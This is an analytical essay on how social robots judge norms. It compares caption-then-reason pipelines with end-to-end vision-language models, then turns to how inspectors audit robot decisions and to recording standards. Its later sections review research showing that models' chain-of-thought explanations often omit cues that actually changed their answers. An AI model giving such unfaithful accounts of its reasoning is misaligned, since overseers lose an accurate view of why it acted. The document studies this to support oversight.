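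The tests were also built differently, and the way NormLens was built favors captions. ChatGPT received a description of an image, such as two people sitting together on a sofa. It then invented an action that would be fine there and named a place or activity where the same action would be wrong, such as driving a car. A search program looked for a photograph whose description resembled that phrase. The fact that decided whether the action was acceptable was therefore usually one that fits in a few words and that a captioner is likely to mention.

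Rezaei and colleagues started from video clips and removed questions whose answers were obvious without the scene. This keeps scores low for models that see only the question, but it doesn't remove questions that a caption could answer. A VLM described each clip and a language model wrote the options from that description, so many of the deciding facts could be put into words. But at least two people then watched each clip and had to agree on the best action, and they could supply their own if no option was right, so some of their choices may depend on details that the description left out.

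### Whether language sets the limit

Rezaei and colleagues go further and say the lower caption scores prove a "fundamental limitation of language" in capturing features such as spatial relationships, visible emotions and physical movement. The best evidence for this may be a comparison of two related OpenAI models. o3-mini scored 41.5% with captions, and o4-mini, a newer model that accepts images, scored 50.0% with video. Some of that difference could come from o4-mini's better reasoning.

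The rest of the data fits the claim poorly. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 2.5 points higher with its own captions than with the question alone, while o3-mini gained 26.5 points from the same captions. The captions must have contained the information o3-mini used, so missing information can't be the main reason for Gemini's low score. With Gemini's captions, o3-mini did about as well as Gemini did with the video (41.5% to 41.7%), so its better reasoning made up for what the captions left out.

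All the captions also came from one small model. Rezaei and colleagues print a prompt for describing clips, apparently the one used for these captions. It specifies about 200 words on what people are doing, their roles and relationships, any relevant emotions, the setting, and how far along the activity is, followed by a note on every third frame. It doesn't mention gaze, posture or the distance between people. The results show what these captions lacked, but a different prompt or a better captioner might have included some of it. Text can state a distance or an angle quite precisely if the writer has measured it.

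The error analysis attributed most mistakes to reasoning about norms, which suggests that vision was not the main problem. But it covered only models that saw the video. Models that read captions probably made more errors caused by missing or false details, and nobody has counted those.

In one example, a person is standing at a scenic viewpoint and the best action is to take a picture. o3-mini inferred from the caption that the person was moving frequently and chose to hold on to a railing, although there was none in the scene. In another, two people need help moving a couch. o3-mini misinterpreted this as a playful activity that needed no help, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the video, interpreted the scene correctly.

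The results by type of norm give the claim some support. The eight best models averaged about 10 points lower accuracy on the hardest type of norm than on the easiest. Models did relatively well on safety and coordination, and worst on politeness and on making intentions clear. Rezaei and colleagues think this is because the right answers for those two depend on subtle cues in faces and body language. Captions might be especially weak on these norms, but the paper doesn't break down the caption scores by type. Video models also do poorly on them, as the experiments on gaze would suggest.

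### A break-even calculation

A pipeline can lose information and still be more accurate if its reasoner makes better use of what remains. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show where the two effects balance.

Suppose each scene contains one norm-relevant cue that decides the right action. A model that doesn't have the cue falls back on its default and is right with probability d = 0.25. An end-to-end model whose vision encoder has picked up the cue is right with probability e = 0.60. A pipeline's reasoner is right with probability r = 0.85 if the cue is in the caption. Let k be the share of these cues that the captioner puts into its captions. The pipeline's accuracy is then

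k·r + (1 − k)·d

It beats the end-to-end model if this is greater than e, which means

k > (e − d) / (r − d) = (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25) ≈ 0.58

The captions must therefore keep more than about 58% of the cues that the vision model detected. If both designs use the same vision model, cues that it missed don't affect the result, because both designs fall back on the default. If the pipeline's captioner detects more cues than the end-to-end model, the captions can omit a larger share of them.

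If the reasoner uses a cue only as well as the end-to-end model does, r equals e and the threshold rises to 100%. The pipeline can then at best match the end-to-end model, and only if its captions include every relevant cue.

False details raise the value of k that the pipeline needs to win. With k = 0.60, the pipeline scores 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.61 and narrowly wins. If a false detail replaces the cue in 10% of the scenes and always leads to the wrong action, the pipeline scores 0.51 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.585 and loses.

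In NormLens, the end-to-end models barely improved on their default, so e was close to d, and GPT-4 could have beaten them with captions that kept only a few of the cues. In EgoNormia, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were almost exactly at break-even. For the lounge robot, k is mostly the share of captions that correctly report where people are looking and how they are sitting, which CaptionQA did not measure.

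### The same model with text and with pictures

Recent results suggest that many models use a cue better when it is given in words than in a picture. That would be a reason to use one model as both captioner and reasoner, even though the calculation seems to leave none.

*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada et al., 2026) tested this with 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries. The pictures in each pair differ in a detail that matters to a local norm. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with koi. Four fish are offensive because one Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for death, while three fish have no special meaning. For each picture, the model is told the country and classifies the behavior as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral. It gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly.

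The researchers gave 12 models the picture alone, the picture with a description, and the description alone. These are the scores of some of them, with the average of all 12:

| Model | Picture | Picture and description | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 23.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 19.6% | 28.1% | 40.2% |
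| Average of 12 models | 18.5% | 27.5% | 32.4% |

Eleven of the 12 models did best without a picture. GPT-5.2 scored 7.5 points lower when it received the picture along with the description. The picture apparently misled the models.

The descriptions in the test probably named the deciding detail far more reliably than a robot's captions would. The researchers made most of the pictures by prompting image generators with written descriptions of the behavior, and the test used reference texts of this kind rather than captions written from the pictures. A captioner might write "a plate decorated with fish" and leave out how many fish there were.

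The break-even formula gives a rough idea of how good real captions would have to be. If the captions leave out the deciding detail, the reasoner can't tell the two pictures in a pair apart, so it will usually give both the same answer and get the pair wrong. That makes d about 0. With the scores from pictures as e and those from descriptions as r, GPT-5.2 would break even if its captions kept the deciding detail for about half of the pairs (22.7 / 45.3), and Gemini 3 Flash would at about 62%. These are shares of all the pairs, not only of those in which the model detected the detail, because the scores from pictures already include the model's failures of perception.

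Yerukola and colleagues conclude that reasoning about norms is the hardest part, because even with descriptions no model got half of the pairs right. That seems fair, but GPT-5.2's score doubled when the description replaced the picture, so getting the relevant detail out of a picture and into the judgment is clearly also a large problem.

### Norm stories as comic strips

Chowdhury and colleagues compared text and pictures in a simpler setting. GPT-4o wrote 30 stories of about 100 words each on five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in line, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person. In some stories, a character follows the norm and may be praised for it. In others, a character breaks it and faces no consequences, receives gentle advice, or is scolded. In the most complicated version, someone also punishes the bystanders who failed to object.

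GPT-4o then turned every story into a four-panel comic strip. Five models answered eight questions about each story and each strip, such as what the norm was and whether anyone violated it. They averaged 95.33% on the stories and 83.58% on the strips. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% on the stories and 92.5% on the strips, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92% and 76.66%.

This result isn't direct evidence for either design. The story is like a perfect caption, since the researchers made the strip from it. Each model also had to write out the strip's story before answering questions about it, so the models partly captioned the pictures themselves. The experiment mostly measures what is lost when a model relies on its own interpretation of a picture instead of an ideal description.

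Some of the loss in accuracy came from the pictures. Two outside evaluators each checked one norm. On the stories, they agreed with the researchers' answers 100% and 97.9% of the time, and on the strips, 95.8% of the time. Chowdhury and colleagues report that a few strips could plausibly be read as a different story.

Questions about stories in which someone is praised for following a norm were among the hardest to answer from the strips. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble recognizing praise in the pictures. In the littering story, the praise is a meaningful gesture and a smile, which the text describes explicitly.

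### When pictures help and when they get in the way

*SocialCoAct* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compared text alone with text plus images, but used transcripts instead of captions. It tested how well VLMs choose gestures for a humanoid robot to make while it speaks. The models received a transcript of a conversation, the robot's reply, and several possible plans matching gestures to parts of the reply. On 239 questions, the study compared three small models with and without frames from the video.

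With the frames, accuracy rose from 39.75% to 48.54% for EgoMind-7B, a model trained on first-person video. Qwen3-VL-2B barely changed, from 43.93% to 45.19%, or three more correct answers. InternVL2.5-2B fell from 30.96% to 26.78%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Whether images help seems to depend on the model, but the last two changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Longer reasoning raised scores more than the images did. A version of Qwen3-VL-2B that reasons at length before answering scored 61.09% on these questions, 16 points more than the ordinary version with the same frames. It was also about 54 times slower, taking roughly half a minute per question. This matters for comparing the two designs because o3-mini, which scored high in EgoNormia, also reasons at length. Rezaei and colleagues warn that such models are usually too slow for a robot. With a faster model, the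 pipeline would probably have scored lower.

*VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs directly, but tested them on what speakers mean rather than on norms. Each of its 1,677 images comes with an ambiguous remark to someone in the scene, and the model chooses what the speaker wants that person to do. For example, a complaint about a parked car might mean that it is blocking a fire hydrant or that it is in a space for disabled drivers.

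End-to-end models were the most accurate, followed by pipelines and then language models with no view of the scene, but all of them did far worse than people. Nam and colleagues chose the questions so that the right answer depended on the image, and the images contain seven objects and four people on average. A captioner that doesn't know the remark can easily leave out the hydrant, which probably explains some of the pipelines' disadvantage. The researchers also found that the models failed mostly by relying on superficial features of the picture rather than understanding the scene.

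### What the comparisons leave uncontrolled

None of these norm tests varies the captioner and the reasoner separately. NormLens and EgoNormia each used one captioner for all the pipelines, and the texts in NormViz and in the study by Chowdhury and colleagues weren't captions from a vision model. So the results can't show how much a pipeline's judgments would improve with a newer captioner or a prompt to describe gaze and posture.

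The researchers also didn't check, for each question, whether the caption contained the deciding detail, so a wrong answer could mean that the captioner left the detail out or that the reasoner failed to use it. The value of k in the break-even formula is still unknown for norms.

These tests also compare a reasoner that takes half a minute with VLMs that answer in a second or two, and a pipeline needs additional time for the caption. Comparing the designs under the same time limit could change the ranking in favor of either design.

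The cues are mostly larger than those in the lounge. In NormViz, they include objects, actions and gestures. EgoNormia contains many natural scenes but doesn't pair scenes that differ only in where someone is looking.

A better test would have one VLM decide what a robot carrying a tray of drinks should do in pairs of lounge photographs that differ only in one person's gaze or posture. The VLM would judge each scene once from each of four inputs: the photograph, its own ordinary caption, a caption it wrote when asked to cover gaze and posture, and a person's description. The test could then swap in other captioners and reasoners one at a time. People would check whether each caption includes the deciding cue, which would give a measured value of k for each captioner.

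## What the caption lets an inspector check

Suppose the lounge robot drives up to the woman in the armchair, stops between her and the door, and offers her a drink. She was watching for a visitor, so she complains. Someone, perhaps the robot's developer, the building manager or an outside investigator, has to find out what went wrong.

This inspector wants to know how the robot interpreted the scene, which norm it applied, and which part of the system failed, because different failures need different repairs. If the robot perceived the woman as looking at it, the developer needs a better captioner or a gaze estimator. If it perceived that she was watching the door but the verdict was still to approach, the fault lies in the reasoner or its prompt. If the verdict was to wait but the robot approached, the developer should examine the software that turns verdicts into movement.

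Video alone can't distinguish these cases, because the robot drives up to her in all of them. Investigators of driverless cars had the same trouble. The cars' simple event recorders showed what went wrong but not why, according to *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, an article from IEEE SA, the standards arm of an international engineering association. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) write in *IEEE P7001* that investigators need to know the events leading up to an accident and, ideally, the details of the robot's internal decision making.

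### The verdict depends on the caption alone

A pipeline is strict if the reasoner receives nothing computed from the image except the caption. Its verdict y then depends on the caption c and the rest of the prompt q, and on nothing else in the image X:

P(y | c, q, X) = P(y | c, q)

Once the inspector has the caption and the prompt, seeing the image does not help them predict the verdict. This follows from how the developer connected the models, so it holds even if nobody understands how either model works internally.

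The prompt q has to include everything else the reasoner received, such as the task, the list of actions, any stated norms, and earlier captions the robot keeps as memory. Some of this may also come from the camera. For example, if a path planner uses the camera to draw up the list of actions, the list carries information about the scene, and the inspector needs a copy of it. The property covers only the verdict, so the movement software may still use the camera to avoid furniture.

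To repeat a decision, the inspector needs the exact text, the version of the reasoner and its settings. A language model's output is usually partly random, so one rerun is weak evidence and the inspector should do perhaps twenty. If the reasoner runs on a supplier's server and the supplier has withdrawn that version, nobody can repeat the decision exactly.

### Four tests on the lounge incident

In this invented case, the robot's log contains the following caption, and the verdict was to approach the woman and offer her a drink.

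> A woman sits in the armchair, about two meters from the robot. Her head is turned toward the robot and she is looking at it.

The inspector can start by comparing the caption with the footage. The footage shows the woman looking at the door, so the captioner got a norm-relevant cue wrong. But this doesn't prove that the error caused the verdict, since the reasoner might have sent the robot over anyway.

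To find out, the inspector replaces the caption with a correct one and reruns the reasoner. If the reasoner selects "approach" in 19 of 20 runs with the logged caption but in only 2 of 20 with the correct one, the captioner's error explains the incident. If it still selects "approach" in 18 of 20 runs with the correct caption, it would have sent the robot over even without the captioner's error. The table shows what each combination suggests.

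| | Correct caption usually gives a good verdict | Correct caption usually gives a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Logged caption was right | An unlucky run, or the movement software | The reasoner or its prompt |
| Logged caption was wrong | The captioner | Both parts |

A correct caption doesn't always help. Han and colleagues found that reference descriptions lowered ChatGPT's average score, so the inspector has to run the test on the case in question.

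A caption written by a person may differ from the logged one in length, order and tone as well as in the facts, so any of these could explain a different verdict. The inspector can remove this ambiguity by changing only one phrase in the logged caption, from "looking at it" to "looking past it at the door". If the verdict changes, the reported gaze decided it. The same method can reveal reliance on details that shouldn't matter. If the robot waits for "a man" but approaches "a woman" in otherwise identical text, the developer needs to fix its reliance on gender.

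An inspector can also edit the prompt to help identify which norm the robot applied. Suppose the robot held back from the pair on the sofa. If it still holds back after the inspector deletes "do not interrupt a private conversation" from the prompt, the reasoner didn't need that instruction. If it then holds back only when the caption describes the two people as talking quietly, it was probably applying some norm about private conversation even without the instruction.

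Finally, the inspector can give the logged caption to other language models. If five others would also have the robot approach the woman, the caption would have misled almost any reasoner, and replacing this one won't help. If all five would have it wait, the original reasoner is unusually quick to approach. Agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is right, since language models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistake. Replaying takes little compute, so a developer who plans to change reasoners could run a month of logged captions through the new one and read only the cases where the verdict changes.

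### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers had studied this kind of inspection before captioners were good enough for it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes models trained to predict a fixed list of named features, called concepts, and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. To grade arthritis in a knee x-ray, for instance, the model first estimates ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, they can correct that value and get a new grade.

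The bottleneck model was about as accurate as an ordinary model on the x-rays, with a typical error of 0.418 on the severity scale compared with 0.441. It was less accurate on photographs of 200 bird species, where it first predicted 112 attributes such as wing color. It misidentified 19.9% of the birds when its two parts were trained together and 24.0% when they were trained independently, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary model. When the researchers simulated an expert correcting some of the wrong concepts, the bottleneck model's accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary model.

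Koh and colleagues also explain why the bottleneck has to be strict. If the part that gives the answer receives both the concepts and the image, the uncorrected evidence still reaches the answer through the image after an expert corrects a concept. The same would happen if the lounge robot's reasoner received the picture along with the caption. Changing "looking at it" to "looking at the door" in the caption would then test the effect of a sentence that contradicts the picture.

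Editing a caption shows how the robot would act in a different scene only if the caption's concepts mean what they appear to mean. A captioner that relies on head direction rather than gaze might write "looking at the robot" about anyone whose head faces it. Editing that phrase still shows how the reasoner responds to the words, but not what the robot would have done if the woman had looked at it, because the captioner might have written the same phrase whether or not she did.

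The main practical difficulty is the fixed list, because someone has to choose the concepts, and a list for a lounge would have to anticipate every cue that could matter. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, had GPT-3 write candidate concepts and used CLIP to match them to images. This brought accuracy close to that of ordinary models without a handmade list. Free text avoids the list. *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (2018) had already replaced images with written descriptions in two tasks, image search and labeling what images contain, to create a bottleneck that people could read.

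The system most similar to a caption-then-reason pipeline is a recent image classifier described in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026). Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues usually had a small VLM write five captions of each image, then trained a text model to name the bird, flower or dish from the captions alone. They report that editing the captions changed the classifications directly and predictably.

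They also automated the search for decisive phrases. Their program deletes a phrase s from the caption c and measures how far the score z for the chosen answer falls:

Δ(s) = max(0, z(c) − z(c without s))

An inspector could do the same with the lounge caption, using the log probability that the reasoner assigns to "approach" as the score. Deleting phrases is quicker than rewriting them but can mislead. If the caption describes the woman as looking at the robot and smiling at it, deleting either phrase may change the score little, because the other still suggests that she wants a drink.

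### Information that leaks through a bottleneck

A bottleneck can carry information that its labels don't describe, which researchers call leakage. Concept models usually pass on a number for each concept rather than a yes or no. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that these numbers can encode more than the probability that the concept is present.

A lounge robot might use the concept "people talking", with a vision model that outputs 0.91 for ordinary conversations and 0.97 when two heads are close together. The part that gives the verdict could learn during training to treat 0.97 as "stay away". The robot would behave well, but an inspector who reads "people talking: yes" both times could not tell why it waited this time and not the last.

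*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage with mutual information. A predicted concept Ĉ leaks if it carries more information about the answer Y than the true concept C does (I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)). According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage makes a model harder to interpret and harder to correct by editing concepts. Rounding every value to yes or no reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Cagliyan and colleagues note that training the two parts independently on rounded values also lowers accuracy considerably.

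A model can have a low leakage score even if its concepts don't decide its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of concept model, using one training run for each. One type, ECBM, scored 0.0017 for leakage about the answer, while a standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so an inspector who edited the concepts would learn nothing about its decisions.

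Cagliyan and colleagues call their design leakage-free by construction. Their text model receives only words, and its training cannot influence the captioner, so the captioner has no opportunity to learn a private code. The same is true of a pipeline of two separately trained models. But if a developer trained the captioner and the reasoner together to produce good verdicts, training would favor any wording that led to those verdicts, even if the reasoner interpreted it differently from a human reader.

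Even with separate training, a captioner may write the name of the bird, which the text model then only has to copy. To prevent this, Cagliyan and colleagues replaced the names of species and larger groups with neutral words such as "the object".

The equivalent in the lounge would be a caption such as "two people who should not be disturbed are sitting on the sofa". This caption already contains the captioner's judgment about norms, and the inspector has no record of the posture or distance it was based on. A developer can forbid such wording in the captioner's prompt and have a program check for it. But it is hard to decide which wording to forbid, because a phrase like "a private conversation" is partly a description and partly a judgment.

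### What the tests can miss

If the captioner puts the woman's gaze in the wrong place, an inspector can learn whether the error is isolated or recurring by rerunning the captioner on the same frame, on a close-up of her face, and on photographs in which people's heads and eyes point in different directions. These tests can't show why the error occurred, because the captioner is as opaque as any other vision model. Many repairs don't require that explanation, since a developer can replace a captioner without knowing the cause of its errors.

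An omitted cue is a more serious problem because nothing in the text shows that it is missing. Suppose the log contains only "A woman sits in the armchair with her head turned toward the robot." The sentence is true, the verdict to approach her looks reasonable, and every reasoner the inspector tries might return the same verdict. Without the footage, the inspector would probably conclude that the robot had done nothing wrong. An invented detail, another of the three faults a caption can have, at least gives the inspector a statement to check.

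Having the captioner fill in a form can expose some omissions. If the form has a line for each person's gaze, "not visible" or an empty line shows that the reasoner had no information about that person's gaze. This works only for cues the developer thought to list. The results with list-like prompts in CaptionQA are also a reason to check whether the form makes the rest of the caption worse.

Readers may also trust a caption because it is well written. Winfield, Booth and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. A fluent paragraph about a lounge could have the same effect on an inspector, who may then see in the footage what the caption led them to expect. As a simple precaution, the inspector could describe the footage in writing before reading the caption.

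The reasoner's explanation may not reflect how it reached its judgment either. Rerunning the reasoner with edited text avoids much of this problem because it measures the reasoner's behavior directly.

### Keeping the footage

An inspector needs a separate record of the scene to tell whether a caption left something out. The most useful images are the exact frames the captioner received. A few frames from between captions are also worth keeping, because the robot may have missed a brief glance that happened then.

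Saving a robot's camera images takes too little storage to be an obstacle. A draft standard for robot recorders uses an example image of 307,200 bytes. Saving one image of that size every four seconds would use about 276 megabytes an hour, or 2.2 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift.

Keeping the pictures gives up part of the privacy advantage of captioning on board the robot. In a nursing home, the recordings would show residents, visitors and staff who may never have agreed to them, sometimes at moments they would not want anyone to see. Blurring the faces would protect people better but would remove the eyes, which are the evidence the inspector needs in this case.

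Deleting the pictures and keeping the captions doesn't remove the privacy problem. A caption that mentions an armchair can identify a resident without naming them if only one resident uses it. Text is also easier to search than video, so someone with access to the log could quickly list every visitor a resident had in the past month.

A reasonable compromise is to keep encrypted frames on the robot for perhaps a day or two, and longer only if someone reports an incident. If a complaint comes after the frames are deleted, the inspector loses that evidence. How long to keep them depends on how much harm the robot could do, so the case for long storage is weaker for a robot that serves drinks than for one that lifts patients.

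### What the standards ask a robot to record

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an "ethical black box", modeled on aircraft flight recorders. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard based on the idea. The recorder stores time-stamped data about what the robot sensed, what it decided and how it moved, and overwrites the oldest records when full. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording doesn't affect the robot's behavior.

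The draft has optional fields for camera frames, sound clips, the robot's replies, and a code and a written reason for each decision. It has no field for captions, but a manufacturer could put them in one of the fields left open for its own use. The draft suggests saving a camera image about every ten seconds, especially for slow robots. That isn't often enough for the lounge incident, since a robot that captions every four seconds would make most of its decisions from frames the recorder didn't keep.

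This is version 0.1, published to invite comments. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) still calls it a draft specification.

IEEE (2021) lists IEEE 7001 as an active standard and offers it free of charge. The standard sets levels of transparency for five groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. The table gives the levels for investigators, as Winfield, Booth and colleagues summarized them from the draft, and what each might mean for a pipeline in the lounge.

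| Level | What the robot or its maker provides | In the lounge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the surroundings that investigators can play back | Footage of the woman and the robot |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor data, commands and movements | Camera frames, the task, the robot's path |
| 3 | The same in a standard format, with high-level decisions | The verdict to approach her |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | The caption, the prompt and the reasoner's explanation |
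| 5 | Tools for viewing the log | A program that shows frame, caption and verdict together |

Level 4 normally requires access inside the robot's control system, which is often hard to get. A pipeline makes this easier because the caption passes from one model to the other as text, and the developer only has to save it. But the levels for investigators are cumulative. A robot that keeps its captions and deletes all its images would have a good record for level 4 and might still fail level 1.

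The standard doesn't require every robot to reach these levels. In the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, which for users means providing a manual. Winfield, Booth and colleagues recommend choosing the levels after assessing the ethical risks. Their example, a cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes, reaches level 3 for investigators without recording personal data. They consider the higher levels unnecessary for this robot because it has few behaviors and doesn't learn. A robot that judges when to interrupt people is harder to investigate without a record of its reasons.

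### Recording duties in European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation imposes a narrow duty to record decisions. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying degrees of autonomy must be able to record data on safety-related decisions by software that performs a safety function. The manufacturer must ensure that this data is kept for a year, solely so that a national authority can check whether the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. A separate log of safety software versions must be kept for five years. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, the regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027.

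The lounge robot's judgments about politeness would probably fall outside this duty. Blocking someone's view is rude but not dangerous, and separate control software usually prevents collisions. It is also unclear whether a pipeline counts as self-evolving if its models don't change after installation. ISO 13482, an older safety standard for personal care robots, leaves a similar gap. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) points out that the standard covers safety hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions, but not ethical ones.

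Another requirement in the regulation is closer to social norms. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt self-evolving machines to respond appropriately to people, for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. The machines must also communicate to their operators what they are going to do and why. This requirement concerns communication during use, so it doesn't oblige anyone to store captions.

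The EU's machinery rules may later impose further duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the law. It requires the European Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 19 on keeping automatically generated logs, to the machinery rules. The EU has set 2 August 2028 as the date by which these requirements should apply.

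They will cover high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or the machine itself, as Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) explains, and they create no immediate duties for machinery in general. A drinks robot whose language model only judges when to approach people may therefore fall outside them. The Commission still has to write the detailed rules, and EUROGIP, a French organization concerned with occupational risks, expects their practical effect to depend on what they contain.

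## What a single model's explanation shows

Suppose the robot that drove up to the woman and blocked her view of the door used an end-to-end model. Its log contains the camera frame, the verdict to approach her, and the chain of thought that the model wrote first. In this invented case, it reads:

> The two people on the sofa are having a private conversation, so I should not interrupt them. The woman in the armchair is on her own and has no drink. I will go over and offer her one.

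The text doesn't mention her eyes. The model may have overlooked them, or it may have misread her as looking at the robot, which could have decided the verdict without appearing in the text. It may also have approached her because she looked frail. The inspector can't tell from the text which of these happened.

### How the image can bypass the reasoning

When an end-to-end model gives its verdict y, its input includes the chain of thought T, the prompt q and the visual tokens from the image X. In general,

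P(y | T, q, X) ≠ P(y | T, q)

In a strict pipeline, the caption takes the place of T and the matching probabilities are equal. In an end-to-end model, the visual tokens can also affect the verdict directly, so the text may omit the real reason for the judgment or give a false one.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written reasoning can mislead people and is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy understanding of the model. In a 2026 revision, they trace the problem partly to how language models compute. Many parts of a model work on a problem in parallel, but text presents one step at a time, so it usually gives only one of several routes to the answer. They note that most of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

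### What makes an explanation faithful

A faithful explanation names what in fact determined the model's answer. Barez and colleagues divide this into four conditions:

- Each step matters to the conclusion (causal relevance). If the robot would still approach after someone changed "has no drink" to "has a drink", that step played no part.
- The conclusion depends on the reasoning (causal dependence), and the reasoning isn't just a justification for a verdict that something else produced.
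- The reasoning includes every critical factor (completeness). If the woman's gaze was critical, the text has to mention it.
- The steps meet the appropriate standards of correct reasoning, such as logic (soundness).

They call the four conditions jointly necessary, but also say soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can reason badly. The looser version suits an inspector better, because an inspector needs an accurate report of bad reasoning. Completeness covers only the causally important factors, so the text needn't list every computation.

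An explanation can also be faithful but wrong about the world. "She is looking at the robot" is false in the lounge, but it is faithful if the model registered her as looking at the robot and approached her for that reason.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a question, asking it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, and keeping the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The cue must have influenced those answers, so a complete explanation would mention it. In text-only experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Even a high rate wouldn't prove that the rest of an explanation is faithful, because the test checks only the cue.

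### Planted cues in pictures

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) ran this test on 12 VLMs, using 100 questions about which of two objects, each marked with a colored box, was closer to the camera. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint naming an answer or asterisks around one option. Others were in the picture, such as a hint written on it, a thicker box around one object, or a change in which object was on the left.

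The researchers asked each question twice, once with a cue favoring the right answer and once with the cue favoring a wrong one. For cases in which the model was right the first time and wrong the second, GPT-4.1 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the cue, mentioned it but dismissed it, or left it out.

Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, acknowledged the cues far more often than the other models, which almost never did. But even the models trained this way acknowledged cues in the picture less often than cues in the text, and they hardly ever mentioned a thicker box or an object's position, although both had shifted their answers.

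Two further tests used cues that occur naturally in photographs. In one, models classified birds as water birds or land birds. Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly classified 98% of birds in their usual surroundings but only 75% of those in the wrong ones. In the other, models judged whether celebrities were blond. The same model was right 92% of the time when hair color and gender followed the usual pattern in the collection, and 82% of the time when they didn't.

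The reasoning mentioned relying on the background for 41% to 94% of the birds, depending on the model. It mentioned relying on gender at most 1% of the time, although many texts referred to the person's gender. The hair color result is less certain because the two groups contained different photographs, so something other than gender may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models' explanations mention cues that seem reasonable to use and omit those that don't, though the researchers can't explain why. If so, the lounge robot's explanations may mention someone's gaze fairly reliably when the model uses it, but their age, clothing or disability much less reliably. For an inspector who suspects unfair treatment, an explanation that doesn't mention such a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

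Some chains of thought supported the right answer and then abruptly switched to the wrong one. An inspector can treat such a switch as a warning that something outside the written reasoning affected the answer. Unfortunately, these switches were less common when the cues were in the picture.

Reading a chain of thought takes almost no effort if the log contains it, but some companies don't release the full text. Balasubramanian and colleagues could get only a summary of the chain of thought from OpenAI's o4-mini, and the summary may leave out acknowledgments that were in the original.

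### Removing an object and checking the explanation

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that removes a cue instead of planting one. An image editor deleted one object from each picture in 5,307 pairs of a picture and a question or statement. Eight open VLMs then responded to both versions. For each pair, the researchers measured how far the probabilities p of the possible answers moved:

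shift = ½ · Σ |p_k − p′_k|

Here p_k is the probability of answer k with the original picture, and p′_k is its probability with the edited one. If the probability of "approach" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and that of "wait" rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the shift is 0.6. Faithful explanations should mention the object mainly when removing it causes a large shift, so the researchers calculated the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentioned the object.

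The correlation was weak when models reasoned before answering, averaging 0.200 on one collection of pictures and 0.129 on the other. It was higher for all eight models when they answered first and explained afterward, averaging 0.303 and 0.264. This may seem surprising, since only reasoning written before the answer can influence it. One possible reason is that a model that has already answered can pick out the objects that support its answer, while step-by-step reasoning may describe much of the picture first.

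A correlation of about 0.3 is still weak, so this doesn't make a later explanation reliable. The experiment also tested only whether the text mentioned an object, and gaze and posture may give different results.

Models can also perceive a detail correctly and then fail to use it correctly in their reasoning. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) tests models on pairs of pictures with several differences. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% on perceiving the differences but only 58.3% on reasoning about them faithfully. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) also describes reasoning that drops or contradicts evidence the model had perceived correctly.

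Longer reasoning may make this worse. According to *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), models express fewer doubts about what they saw as their reasoning goes on, while doubts about their own argument peak around the middle. So a long explanation of the lounge scene may look careful even though its later steps rely less and less on the picture.

### Does a missing cue make an explanation unfaithful?

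Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a planted hint may just be incomplete, and the steps it includes may still have contributed to the answer. They tested this on language models, without using images.

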